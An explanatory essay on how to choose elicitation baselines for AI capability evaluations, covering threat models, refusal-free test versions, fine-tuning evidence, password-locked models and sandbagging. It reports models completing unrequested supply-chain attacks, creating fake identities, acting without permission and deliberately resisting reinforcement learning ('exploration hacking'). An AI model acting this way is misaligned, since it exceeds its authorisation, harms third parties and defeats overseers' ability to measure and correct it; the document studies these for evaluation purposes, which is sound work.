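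None of this contradicts the inequality, because the larger set still contains the simpler set-up. But an upgrade may remove the simpler set-up. *LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026) gives a toy example in which a system has to say whether two random bits differ. The old version sees only the first bit, always gives the same answer and is wrong half the time. The upgrade sees both bits and would always be right with enough computation. Within the fixed budget, however, it can no longer run the old rule, and the only rule it can run is always wrong.

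Chance can also reverse the order. If we treat the 40 intrusion tasks as a random sample from a larger pool, a score of 18 has a standard error of about 3 tasks, so a score of 16 under a more generous baseline would not be surprising.

An evaluator can prevent most of these reversals by keeping the best earlier set-up as an option whenever she permits more, and reporting the highest score. The highest of several noisy scores is probably partly luck, so she should test that set-up again on new tasks.

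### Elicitation without limits

Now let E contain every possible elicitation. One trains M on worked solutions to the 40 tasks until it can repeat them. Another puts the solutions in the prompt, and another gives M a tool that breaks into the network as soon as M types "go". With all of these allowed, M can solve all 40 tasks, but so can a much weaker model, or an untrained network large enough to memorise the solutions. The sixth candidate therefore gives almost every model the same score, which is the wrong answer when we ask which of two models is more dangerous.

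Requiring success on unseen tasks only means that the training has to teach intrusion more generally. Forbidding training isn't enough either. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single Transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, can compute any computable function with fixed weights if it gets the right prompt. The prompt is a program for a simple imaginary machine with two tapes. Its instructions tell the machine to move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction or stop. The network follows the program and records each step in its output. A computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, takes the network at most on the order of t log t steps.

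The prompt in this proof contains the method for finding the answers, and the same weights would work for any other method. The prompt can't simply list the answers, because it is finite and has to work for infinitely many inputs. Qiu and colleagues constructed their network for the proof and assumed that its arithmetic is exact, so the theorem doesn't imply that M could run a long program without mistakes. But it does show that a "prompts only" rule may not limit E enough for us to learn what the weights contribute.

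An unlimited E contains every possible string of text, including a prompt that describes the solution to the task. This is true even if nobody knows the solution, as when the task is to find an undiscovered flaw. C therefore gives no information about M until somebody limits E.

### Whether the weights settle the matter

One side of the dispute takes this as proof that a baseline is correct only for a purpose. C is uninformative until someone limits E, and people choose limits for reasons, such as what a thief could afford or what customers are likely to type. Different reasons lead to different limits, so a value of C can be correct only relative to a reason for wanting it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes a mild version of this view, that how to interpret an evaluation may depend on its objective and on where people will use the system.

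The argument assumes that only somebody's purposes can set the limit, and the other side can deny that. Perhaps the weights themselves set a limit, if we allow elicitations that release an ability the model already has and exclude those that provide it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the cognitive scientist Chaz Firestone's definition of competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". Those rules and states are in the model regardless of what anyone wants to know about it. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses a similar definition and says that interference between mechanisms inside the model can hide competence. The format of a test can hide it too. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model that can't answer a psychological test in the required format may still show the relevant understanding in the probabilities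 it gives to the possible answers.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. Steering means adding a pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. They extracted a pattern associated with step-by-step reasoning from one model, Qwen1.5-14B, and applied it to a smaller one, Qwen1.5-7B. The smaller model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose from 8.0% to 20.1%. The version trained to follow instructions reached only 18.2%, even when prompted to reason step by step. The pattern is unlikely to have contained the solutions, because it came from a small set of questions without answers. The method helped more where the model already had more of the ability.

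This is good evidence that weights differ in what they make easy, but it doesn't determine which baseline to use. Balasubramanian and colleagues count a capability as present when average performance over some distribution of questions and prompts stays above a threshold, and someone has to choose the distribution and the threshold. Firestone's definition has a similar gap for long tasks. M might contain every rule needed for a network intrusion and still lose track of its plan after 200 steps. Whether it can do the whole job then depends on how much of the note-keeping the agent software does for it.

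Another argument for a fact about the weights comes from how evaluators treat failures. They describe capability estimates as too high or too low, which makes sense only if there is something to estimate. METR calls some failures "spurious", such as refusals or a bug that cuts off the instructions, and considers them unrelated to "underlying capability levels". Its *autonomy evals guide* warns that the procedure may overestimate capabilities if testers wrongly treat a failure as spurious, and may underestimate them if some failures are misclassified. The European code in *AI Act Documents* likewise mentions bugs and refusals that might lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates".

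That last point is right, but the something can be C for a particular E. METR states its target as the capabilities "likely to be accessible with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", and an estimate of that can be wrong. A failure is then spurious if some permitted elicitation would easily remove it, so which failures are spurious can depend on what is permitted. M's refusals are spurious if we are asking about a thief, who can train them away, but they count if we are asking what customers will get. So the practice presupposes a target, which can differ between evaluations. METR also describes its recommendations as reasoned guesses and hasn't confirmed by experiment that its types of failure are natural groupings.

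People who think capability is a fact about the weights can take a better position, which is that capability is a curve over the cost of elicitation. If E includes every elicitation up to a given cost, raising that cost can only add to E, so C never falls. M might reach 12 tasks at $1,000, 18 at $20,000 and 23 at $200,000 (these figures are invented). Once we have settled how to measure cost, the curve is a fact about M and doesn't depend on what anyone wants to use M for. Harding and Sharadin similarly propose measuring how hard an ability is to elicit by the computation needed for fine-tuning. The curve also accounts for the untrained network, which can reach 40 tasks too, but only at the cost of training it.

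M is better at intrusion for any purpose if its curve is above N's at every cost, but if the curves cross, the answer depends on how much the user can spend. The choice of cost measure also matters, because ranking the elicitations by money may give a different order from ranking them by skilled labour. Applying a threshold of 20 tasks requires choosing a point on the curve, and the weights don't determine which one. So there is a fact about what the weights support, but it isn't a single number, and choosing one requires a purpose.

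### Regulators and the demand for one number

A regulator has to decide whether a model needs safeguards, and can't easily write a curve into law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold avoids the choice of baseline because it doesn't measure performance. But it doesn't decide every case. The European Commission says that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in designating it as a systemic risk, and both depend on the set-up.

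It is reasonable to want one number, but that only means someone has to choose a baseline. Cars have official fuel-consumption figures, although a car uses different amounts of fuel in town and on a motorway. The official figure is useful because everyone knows which test produced it. A regulator can likewise write E into the rule for AI models. If the rule has to cover both attackers and ordinary use, as the European code does, the regulator can require a test for each and act on the higher score. Developers may then tune their models to the official test, as they may with any published standard.

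The right baseline depends on the purpose, but some baselines are still worse than others. A driver who plans a motorway journey from the town figure has made a mistake, even though the figure is accurate. If M's developer is worried that someone will steal the weights, E has to include fine-tuning, because a thief can fine-tune. A score of 18 without it doesn't show that M is below the threshold of 20 for that purpose. Some choices are bad for any purpose, such as leaving a bug in the evaluators' own software that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators can also choose a purpose in bad faith, as when a developer sees scores of 18 and 23 and only then decides that fine-tuning is irrelevant, because it wants a particular verdict. The developer should write down the purpose and the permitted elicitations before anyone runs the test.

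## Setting the baseline from the threat and the decision

A specific enough threat model determines most of an evaluation's settings, because most of them correspond to things that an attacker either has or lacks. A statement of purpose, such as "We want to know whether criminals could use M to break into networks", leaves the settings open, including how many tokens to allow and whether to fine-tune.

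### From the threat to the settings

Before they run anything, the evaluators should answer six questions:

1. What will somebody decide on the strength of the result?
2. What harm are they worried about?
3. Who would cause it?
4. What access would that actor have? It could be the product, a programming interface (which lets the actor's own software send requests to the model), a fine-tuning service, or the weights themselves, stolen or published.
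5. How much money, skill and time would the actor have?
6. How long will it be until the next evaluation?

The harm determines which tasks to test and what counts as success. If a single break-in would cause the harm and the attacker can keep trying, it makes sense to count a task as solved when at least one of five attempts works. If the real target would lock the intruder out after one failure, only the first attempt should count.

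A threshold often already specifies the actor. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model High for biology and chemistry if it gives meaningful help to novices, meaning people with a basic relevant technical background, in creating a known threat. Testers therefore have to find out what a novice could get from the model. A model can reach Critical by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. In testing for this, testers can supply expert prompts and correct the model's mistakes, because the expert would do so too. A model can also reach Critical by completing the whole engineering or synthesis cycle through connected tools and equipment without human intervention. To test that ability, testers have to give the model the tools but no human hints.

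A model meets OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement if it has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The relevant actors are OpenAI's own staff, who may have better tools than any customer.

The table shows what the answers about access and resources imply for each setting. It applies when evaluators are deciding whether the model needs safeguards, so they test a version that doesn't refuse.

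| Answer | Version and training | Tools and agent software | Tokens and attempts | Testers' effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access through the product | Refusal-free, no fine-tuning | Those in the product, plus anything the actor can do by hand | Up to the product's usage limits | Writing prompts |
| Access through a programming interface | Refusal-free, no fine-tuning | Anything the actor could download or write | What the actor can pay for | Prompts and software |
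| Access to a fine-tuning service | Refusal-free, plus any training the service can carry out | As for the programming interface | As for the programming interface | Also preparing training data |
| Stolen or published weights | Any training the actor could afford | Anything the actor could download or write | What the actor's own or rented hardware can run | Also running the training |
| More money | More training, if access allows it | Paid tools | Larger budgets, more attempts | Hired specialists |
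| More skill | Better training data and methods | Custom software | Less waste, so more from the same budget | More expert testers |
| More time | More rounds of training | More debugging | More attempts, unless the target reacts | A longer search for a good set-up |
| Longer until the next evaluation | Methods likely to spread by then | Software likely to exist by then | Budgets at the prices expected by then | More search, or a larger safety margin |

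Money is the easiest resource to convert into a setting, but evaluators have to convert it separately for each target. Suppose that tokens cost $5 per million (an invented price). M scored 18 with up to five attempts per task and 20 million tokens per attempt, so an attacker using the same limits to break into one network would pay at most $500. The evaluators have 40 tasks and could pay up to $20,000. If they tried to match the attacker by spending $500 on the whole suite, they would have $12.50 per task, which buys 2.5 million tokens instead of 100 million.

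Skill is harder to convert, partly because a novice attacker can borrow it by downloading agent software that a good programmer has posted online. Evaluators should therefore usually give even a novice the best public software, and represent his lack of skill in the work he can't download, such as noticing that M has gone wrong halfway through an intrusion.

People will rely on an evaluation's result until the next evaluation, so the baseline should match the attacker who will exist at the end of that period, when computation will probably be cheaper. If the price of tokens halved every six months, an attacker who can afford 5 million tokens per attempt today could afford 20 million in a year. A team that won't test again for a year should therefore allow 20 million.

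Testing more often makes the forecast easier but leaves less time for elicitation. Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline because its teams were still refining their elicitation (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval is reasonable, but it requires evaluators to consider attackers six months ahead instead of three.

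### Safeguards on or off

Evaluators who want to know whether M needs safeguards have to test it without them. Otherwise the reasoning is circular. The product solves only 2 tasks, largely because it refuses the others, so the developer could conclude that M is harmless and remove the refusals as unnecessary. Customers would then have a model that can solve 12 tasks, or 18 with good software and enough money.

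To find out whether the safeguards are good enough, evaluators should switch them back on and have skilled people try to get past them. OpenAI covers capability and safeguards separately, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report. In a Safeguards Report, it may argue that malicious users can't get the capability out because the model's refusals withstand attempts to circumvent them. It may also argue that monitoring will stop such users before they do unacceptable harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. A test of the refusal-free version can't support any of these arguments, because it removes the refusals and doesn't examine monitoring or who has access.

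A jailbreak is a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, and the refusal-free version stands in for one that nobody has found yet. If the testers had only the ordinary version, they would have to find a jailbreak themselves. A failed intrusion might then mean that M can't hack, or only that the testers aren't good at jailbreaking. OpenAI asks for a version that hardly ever refuses on the relevant tests, and accepts that this may require a separate variant of the model.

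The substitution isn't perfect. An attacker's jailbreak may make M less competent, for instance if he has to disguise the intrusion as a story and leaves out technical details. The refusal-free result would then be somewhat higher than he could achieve, which is the safer error when deciding whether to build safeguards. But the training that removes refusals could also damage M's skills and make the result too low. Testers can check for such damage by giving the original and refusal-free versions harmless tasks about as hard as the intrusion, such as repairing a network.

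A report also needs to list which safeguards were off, because switching off the classifiers (separate filters on the model's inputs and outputs) leaves the model's own refusals in place.

In a recent example, UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of simulated runs, Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside the permitted ones, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Such attacks reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* adds that in independent tests described in OpenAI's system card, Astra created fake identities and sometimes asked for permission, then carried on without getting it.

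Astra's 29.2% shows that it could complete such an attack in the simulation, but the percentage measures a tendency, because nobody had asked for the attack. It also isn't an estimate for the released product, whose classifiers might block some of the steps.

UK AISI used similar settings in another exercise, which compared seven models over 122 runs on two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. It gave the agents open internet access because it wanted the conditions to reflect what a capable human attacker could do. It also switched off the classifiers, a step OpenAI describes as a way to measure the model's underlying capability. CyberScoop reports that the institute said these conditions "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public".

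That exercise also showed a danger of removing safeguards. The instructions specified which networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but didn't explicitly cover how the agents could use the internet. While looking for a way into the simulated network, GPT-5.6 Sol took two actions the institute hadn't authorised. The institute accepted that its design choices had "to some degree" made this behaviour possible. Evaluators who give a model an attacker's freedom should expect to need tighter containment than for a test of the ordinary product.

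### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring this procedure. As the Future of Life Institute paraphrases it, the code calls for elicitation that matches potential misuse actors as well as expected use. A developer still has to decide which misuse actors are realistic and what resources they have. The European Commission describes the code as voluntary, though companies can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to providers of the most advanced models, those the Act treats as posing systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must also use risk tiers with safety margins to judge whether the risks are acceptable before they go further with development or release.

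OpenAI is more specific about the settings. It intends its evaluations to approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract", so it uses the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses and the best agent software available at the time. It also adjusts the test to the access it expects attackers to have, for example by fine-tuning the model if it plans to release the weights.

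This is a good standard because it defines sufficient elicitation in terms of the attacker. But the passage doesn't specify a token budget, number of attempts or length of search, so two teams could follow it, one using 1 million tokens and the other 20 million, and report different scores. It also isn't clear whether "available" means available to OpenAI or to the attacker. If OpenAI's best agent software is private, a test that uses it may overstate what an outsider could do, but not what someone inside the company could.

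The current version of this framework dates from April 2025 and will probably be replaced soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for its legal duties in California and Europe. The framework's passage on elicitation doesn't name an actor to match, but some of its risk tiers name who the model would help. The second cyber tier covers models that give substantial help to small organisations, and the second tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks covers models that help novices. An evaluator could derive settings from those descriptions. The document is only the public summary of what OpenAI prepares under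 the European code, and the full version may be more precise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February 2026 and now in version 3.4, provides for Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all the company's deployed models, and for outside reviewers of those reports. It would be sensible for these reviewers to check the baseline behind each result. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or generating several answers and keeping the best. It thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low. But those evaluations fell short of what even a poor and unskilled attacker could do, since anyone can ask a model to think step by step.

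Company policies are often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a test complied with them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

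These figures cover whole policies, from security to governance, so they don't show which company elicits its models best. Stelling and colleagues scored what the companies had written, which they acknowledge may differ from what the companies do. Anthropic has also replaced its policy since the study. The more useful finding for an evaluator is that companies often write that they "may consider" an action or will take it "as appropriate", which an outsider can't test. "We will use sufficient elicitation" is also untestable unless the company specifies whom the elicitation must match.

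The wording could also have legal consequences. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California requires large frontier developers to publish such policies and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own policy. What counts as a violation is still legally unclear, but a developer that names an attacker and a token budget is easier to accuse of violating its policy than one that promises "appropriate" testing. A regulator who wants specific baselines may therefore have to require them.

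### Guessing at attackers

Nobody knows exactly what a given criminal group can spend, so this procedure rests partly on guesses. Evaluators who skip the questions are also guessing, because testing with a budget of 1 million tokens and no fine-tuning assumes an attacker with those limits. Leaving that assumption unstated makes it harder for anyone to object that real attackers have more resources. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that a company that doesn't state how much risk it accepts still sets a level through the safeguards it chooses, and that outsiders then find this level difficult to scrutinise.

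A wrong guess also matters less if it doesn't change the verdict. M's scores of 12 and 18 are both below the threshold, so the evaluators needn't agree on which of those set-ups is more realistic, although 18 is close enough that chance could affect the verdict. They do need to establish whether anyone could fine-tune M, because that changes the verdict. They would probably learn more by examining the security of M's weights than by estimating criminals' budgets.

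Future attackers are a harder problem, because a test that matches today's attackers understates what next year's could do. Evaluators can allow for future price drops by using a larger budget, but they can't test M with agent software that nobody has written yet. OpenAI responds by treating any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, watching for new techniques and reassessing when necessary. In its governance document, OpenAI also adds safety margins and says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

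Looking ahead only to the next evaluation works better for hosted models than for models with published weights. If someone releases much better agent software in the spring, the developer of a hosted model can retest the model and add safeguards for every user. A developer that has published the weights can repeat the test but can't recall the copies, so the evaluators have to look beyond the next evaluation.

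Companies can also be tempted to choose a convenient attacker. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models, so the company approves its own description of the attacker. Stelling and colleagues found that independent oversight is largely missing from companies' policies, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. An outsider can help even without access to the model. For example, a security expert who reads "the attacker has $50 and no programming experience" can say whether that describes the attackers she deals with.

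### Choosing the baseline for Model M

Suppose M's developer plans to host the model, keep the weights secure and offer no fine-tuning service. The developer worries that a criminal group will use M to break into company networks. The group has API access, a few competent programmers and about $500 to spend on each network, at the prices expected over the six months until the next evaluation.

The group could download or write good agent software and pay for five attempts of 20 million tokens. That matches the third of M's four baselines, so the relevant result is 18 of 40 tasks. The product's score of 2 is irrelevant because the developer is deciding whether M needs stronger safeguards. The score of 12 comes from worse software and a smaller budget than the group would have, and the score of 23 depends on training the group couldn't carry out.

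If the developer plans to publish the weights, the group can fine-tune M on similar intrusion tasks, provided it can get the data and pay for the training. The relevant result is then 23, which puts M over the threshold. The usual safeguards would also offer little protection, because the group could train away the refusals and run M without classifiers. Not publishing the weights may be the only adequate safeguard.

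| Decision | Relevant result, of 40 | Against the threshold of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Does hosted M, without fine-tuning and with protected weights, need stronger safeguards against misuse? | 18 | Below, narrowly |
| Does M need them if customers can fine-tune it through a service? | 23, if the service can carry out the same training | Above |
| How well must the developer guard M's weights? | 23 | Above |
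| Can the developer safely publish M's weights? | 23 | Above |

Checks on training data are a safeguard, so the developer of a fine-tuning service can't assume that they work when it decides whether M needs safeguards, even though it may expect to reject a data set full of examples of network intrusions. It can test the checks separately by having people submit disguised versions of the same training data.

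The score of 18 also assumes that nobody steals the weights, so the developer can't use it to argue that they need little protection.

The relevant result can also change while M stays the same. OpenAI lists enabling fine-tuning and releasing weights among the changes that can make an earlier report on a model's capabilities inapplicable. If M's developer releases the hosted product in January based on the 18 and wants to add a fine-tuning service in March, it should first revisit the question about access.

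## Fine-tuning and the line between bringing out an ability and teaching it

Model M solved 18 intrusion tasks before the evaluators fine-tuned it on similar tasks, and 23 afterwards. Fine-tuning can raise a score by removing a refusal, bringing out a skill the model already had or teaching it a new one, and evaluators can't tell from the score alone which of these happened. They can use a threat model to determine whether an attacker could carry out the same training, but not what the training did to M.

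Whether fine-tuning brought out the ability or taught it makes no difference to a thief who can train the stolen weights, because he gets 23 either way. It matters when evaluators judge how many other people could do the same. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that actors with few resources may be able to bring out a latent capability, since this can take very little data and computation, whereas teaching a new one takes more information. The distinction also matters for customers who can't fine-tune M. If M already had the skill, one of them may find a prompt that brings it out, which is much less likely if the skill came from the fine-tuning data.

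### What it means for the skill to be there already

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt would get good responses from it across a representative set of inputs. The capability is hidden from anyone who doesn't know a prompt that brings it out. Like Harding and Sharadin, Greenblatt and colleagues want to exclude prompts that supply the ability, such as one that includes a French–English dictionary in a test of translating single words.

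Evaluators fine-tune in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce demonstrations, which are examples of the task done well. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Supervised fine-tuning can teach new abilities, because demonstrations may come from a stronger model and contain methods the trained model would never have found. Reinforcement learning often just makes existing behaviour more common. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) reject the view that supervised fine-tuning only brings out abilities and reinforcement learning creates them.

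Their argument uses a standard result. Reinforcement learning on language models often includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. The ideal outcome of such training, for a given prompt, is

q(y) = p(y) × e^(R(y)/β) / Z

Here p(y) is the original model's probability of giving response y, q(y) is its probability after training, R(y) is the reward for that response, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

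Suppose M produces a working attack once in 1,000 attempts, a working attack earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a working attack by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and M succeeds in about 96% of attempts. Someone who tried M five times before training and five times after would probably see it fail every time before and succeed nearly every time after, although the training only reweighted what M already did. If M had started at one success in a trillion attempts, the same formula would raise its success rate only to about one in 45 million. In practice M wouldn't improve even that much, because it would never produce a success to reward during training.

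Language models give almost every string of text some probability, so it is useless to ask whether the original model could possibly have produced a response. Li and Liu instead ask what it could practically have produced within a budget. They call training "elicitation" if it changes the probabilities of responses within that range, and "creation" if it changes the range itself. The range depends on the sampling method, how success is recognised and how much computation is allowed. An evaluator who allows 10 attempts and one who allows 10,000 may therefore correctly classify the same training differently.

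### Four kinds of evidence

The amount of data the training needed is the most direct evidence. Harding and Sharadin suggested that if a very small amount of fine-tuning is enough, the model probably had the ability already. The following invented results show why evaluators should train M on several amounts of data, and not only on all of it:

| Demonstrations used | Tasks solved if M mostly had the skill | Tasks solved if the training mostly taught it |
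|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 20 | 22 | 18 |
| 200 | 23 | 19 |
| 2,000 | 23 | 23 |

Both columns start at 18 and end at 23, so an evaluator who trained M only once, on all 2,000 demonstrations, couldn't tell them apart.

Counting demonstrations is crude, because a 50-page record of an intrusion contains far more information than the letter that answers a multiple-choice question. Donoway and colleagues measure the information itself. Before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is large when the model gave the correct answer a low probability. They subtract the loss that the finished model has on new examples, then add up the differences:

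Excess description length = sum over all training examples of (loss just before training on the example − final loss on new examples)

If the losses on four examples are 6, 2, 1 and 1 bits and the final loss is 1 bit, the total loss above the final level is 5 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 6 bits. The first example accounts for 5 of these, as one would expect if the model only needed to learn which of its abilities to use. For instance, the answer to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4", "2 × 2" or "A simple addition problem". A model that can give all three may need only one example to learn which kind of answer the testers want.

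Teaching an ability tends to look different from bringing one out. If a task draws on 50 concepts and each example covers one at random, it takes about 225 examples on average to cover them all. Until then, each new example may help more than the one before. Donoway and colleagues use simplified models for these points and don't claim that real networks follow them exactly. The measure also depends on the training method, so evaluators should keep the method fixed when they compare models.

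Donoway and colleagues also warn that a model can learn the format of an answer much faster than the skill needed to produce it. This applies to almost any capability test. If M's first 20 demonstrations only taught it to submit its results in the accepted format, its score would jump without any change in its ability to break into networks. They recommend measuring the loss only on the part of the text that contains the answer.

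Evaluators can limit how many weights fine-tuning changes, as well as how much data it uses. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes a procedure that updates a random fraction of the model's weights for 100 steps, scores the behaviour every 10 steps and divides each score by what full fine-tuning achieves at the same step. It then compares the model with others of similar size that are believed to lack the behaviour. This comparison matters most, because learning to hack from twenty demonstrations is weak evidence that a model already had the ability if an older model that can't hack learns just as fast.

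If the demonstrations include solutions to the test tasks, a higher score may only show that M memorised them. Removing exact copies isn't enough, because a demonstration on another network with the same flaw also gives M the key step. A fair split keeps whole families of tasks out of the training data. Evaluators should also record who or what produced the demonstrations, because successful runs by a stronger model can teach M that model's methods.

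If the gain carries over to tasks unlike the training tasks, memorisation is a poor explanation. A broad gain from narrow training also suggests that M already had the skill, since twenty demonstrations of one kind of intrusion can't have taught it about all the others. A gain that doesn't carry over is harder to interpret. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) describes how a model can learn to exploit a spurious cue in the fine-tuning data, which helps with those examples but not with the wider range of tasks they came from. Training can therefore bring out the model's existing ability to recognise the cue without providing any evidence about the ability being evaluated.

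The last kind of evidence comes from the original model. If it sometimes succeeds when evaluators sample it many times, the training didn't create the ability from nothing, although some of the successes will be guesses when a task has only a few possible answers. Failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that fails a task five times out of five could still have a true success rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 128 failures out of 128, the rate could still be about 2.3%.

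### Models trained to hide a skill

With an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain whether a skill was there before fine-tuning. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by deliberately hiding skills in models. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password, and compared the result to how the model performed with it.

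They did this for writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining faults in code and answering multiple-choice questions, using models of about 7 billion parameters (weights). On tasks with long answers, supervised fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. The multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each answer contains little information.

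Training on problems from one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, even when each area had its own password. But training on a subject that had never been locked did little to unlock the locked subjects. An evaluator who suspects that M is hiding intrusion skills should therefore include intrusion tasks in the training data and not rely on harmless programming exercises.

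When the locked models were fine-tuned on poor demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, they ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below what they could do with the password. Adding more demonstrations didn't close the gap. Greenblatt and colleagues note that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and they think their result weakens what one can conclude from such a test. This problem will grow as models overtake the people and models that could demonstrate a task for them.

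Reinforcement learning needs a way to recognise success but no demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues used a version they call expert iteration, in which they trained the model on the best 64 of its 640 attempts and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the model's hidden skill at writing and criticising code. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct solution because it was imitating a very weak model.

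These experiments probably make hidden skills look easier to recover than they would be in practice. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the models to do well on exactly these tasks, which may have made the skills unusually easy to recover. They also added most of the locks by fine-tuning, which is easy to undo. When they trained tiny models from scratch with the lock built in, unlocking took two to four times as much data, though still not a large amount.

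Hofstätter and colleagues took up the method in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), comparing supervised fine-tuning, training against refusals, and prompts that include worked examples. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods based on fine-tuning were generally the most effective in that comparison. An evaluator who has tried only prompts has therefore not yet used the generally most effective kind of method for finding a hidden skill.

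### Models that hold back during training

Password-locked models don't resist the training that unlocks them, but a model that was sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, might. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries, so if the model never makes a good attempt, there is nothing to reinforce. Jang and colleagues call it exploration hacking when a model strategically changes what it tries during training to influence the outcome.

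To see whether a model can resist reinforcement learning, Jang and colleagues trained models to underperform on selected tasks in biosecurity and AI research, then used reinforcement learning to try to bring the performance back. Some of the models resisted while still doing well on related tasks. The experiment shows that resistance is possible, but because the researchers had taught the models to resist, it doesn't show that any model has done so by its own choice. In a separate test, current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training. The researchers found that these models were limited more by their inclination to act on such a plan than by their ability to form one.

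If M's score stays flat throughout reinforcement learning, M may lack the skill or may be avoiding good attempts. Evaluators can use other checks to tell which. Jang and colleagues detected their resistant models by monitoring the models' reasoning or actions, and by adding random noise to their weights. Supervised fine-tuning on good examples quickly recovered the suppressed skills, because the model doesn't choose the examples it learns from. The two training methods therefore partly make up for each other's limits. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, and supervised fine-tuning works even if the model won't explore, but neither works when a model holds back on a task nobody can demonstrate.

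### OpenAI's worst-case test of its open-weight model

In August 2025, OpenAI used fine-tuning to help decide whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how the company trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They had in mind an attacker with technical expertise, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing power, who could train the model much further but couldn't build one like it from scratch.

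The researchers first used reinforcement learning to bring the model's refusal rate on unsafe prompts close to zero while preserving its general abilities. Then they trained it further on biology with a web browser, and on hacking challenges with a command line and a browser. They compared the results with o3, an OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its High threshold in both domains.

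In biology, the trained model improved substantially on many tests. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one test and scored lower on the others. The two models were about equal on a set of outside tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browser. On one test, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so a large part of the gain there came from removing the refusal rather than from a new skill.

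In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. The original model never refused the hacking tests, so the training had no refusals to remove, and the small improvement on the hardest set of challenges was within the margin of error. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches, problems that had little to do with hacking.

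A sandbagging model could fail in the same ways, so failure records like these don't show whether gpt-oss had a hidden skill. But OpenAI also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful runs by an internal model, and that didn't help either. Given what Jang and colleagues later found about supervised fine-tuning, this is some evidence that gpt-oss had little hidden skill.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model hadn't reached High in either domain, even after this training. OpenAI also concluded that releasing the model might add slightly to what people could already do in biology with open-weight models, but wouldn't substantially advance it. The test results contributed to the decision to release the model.

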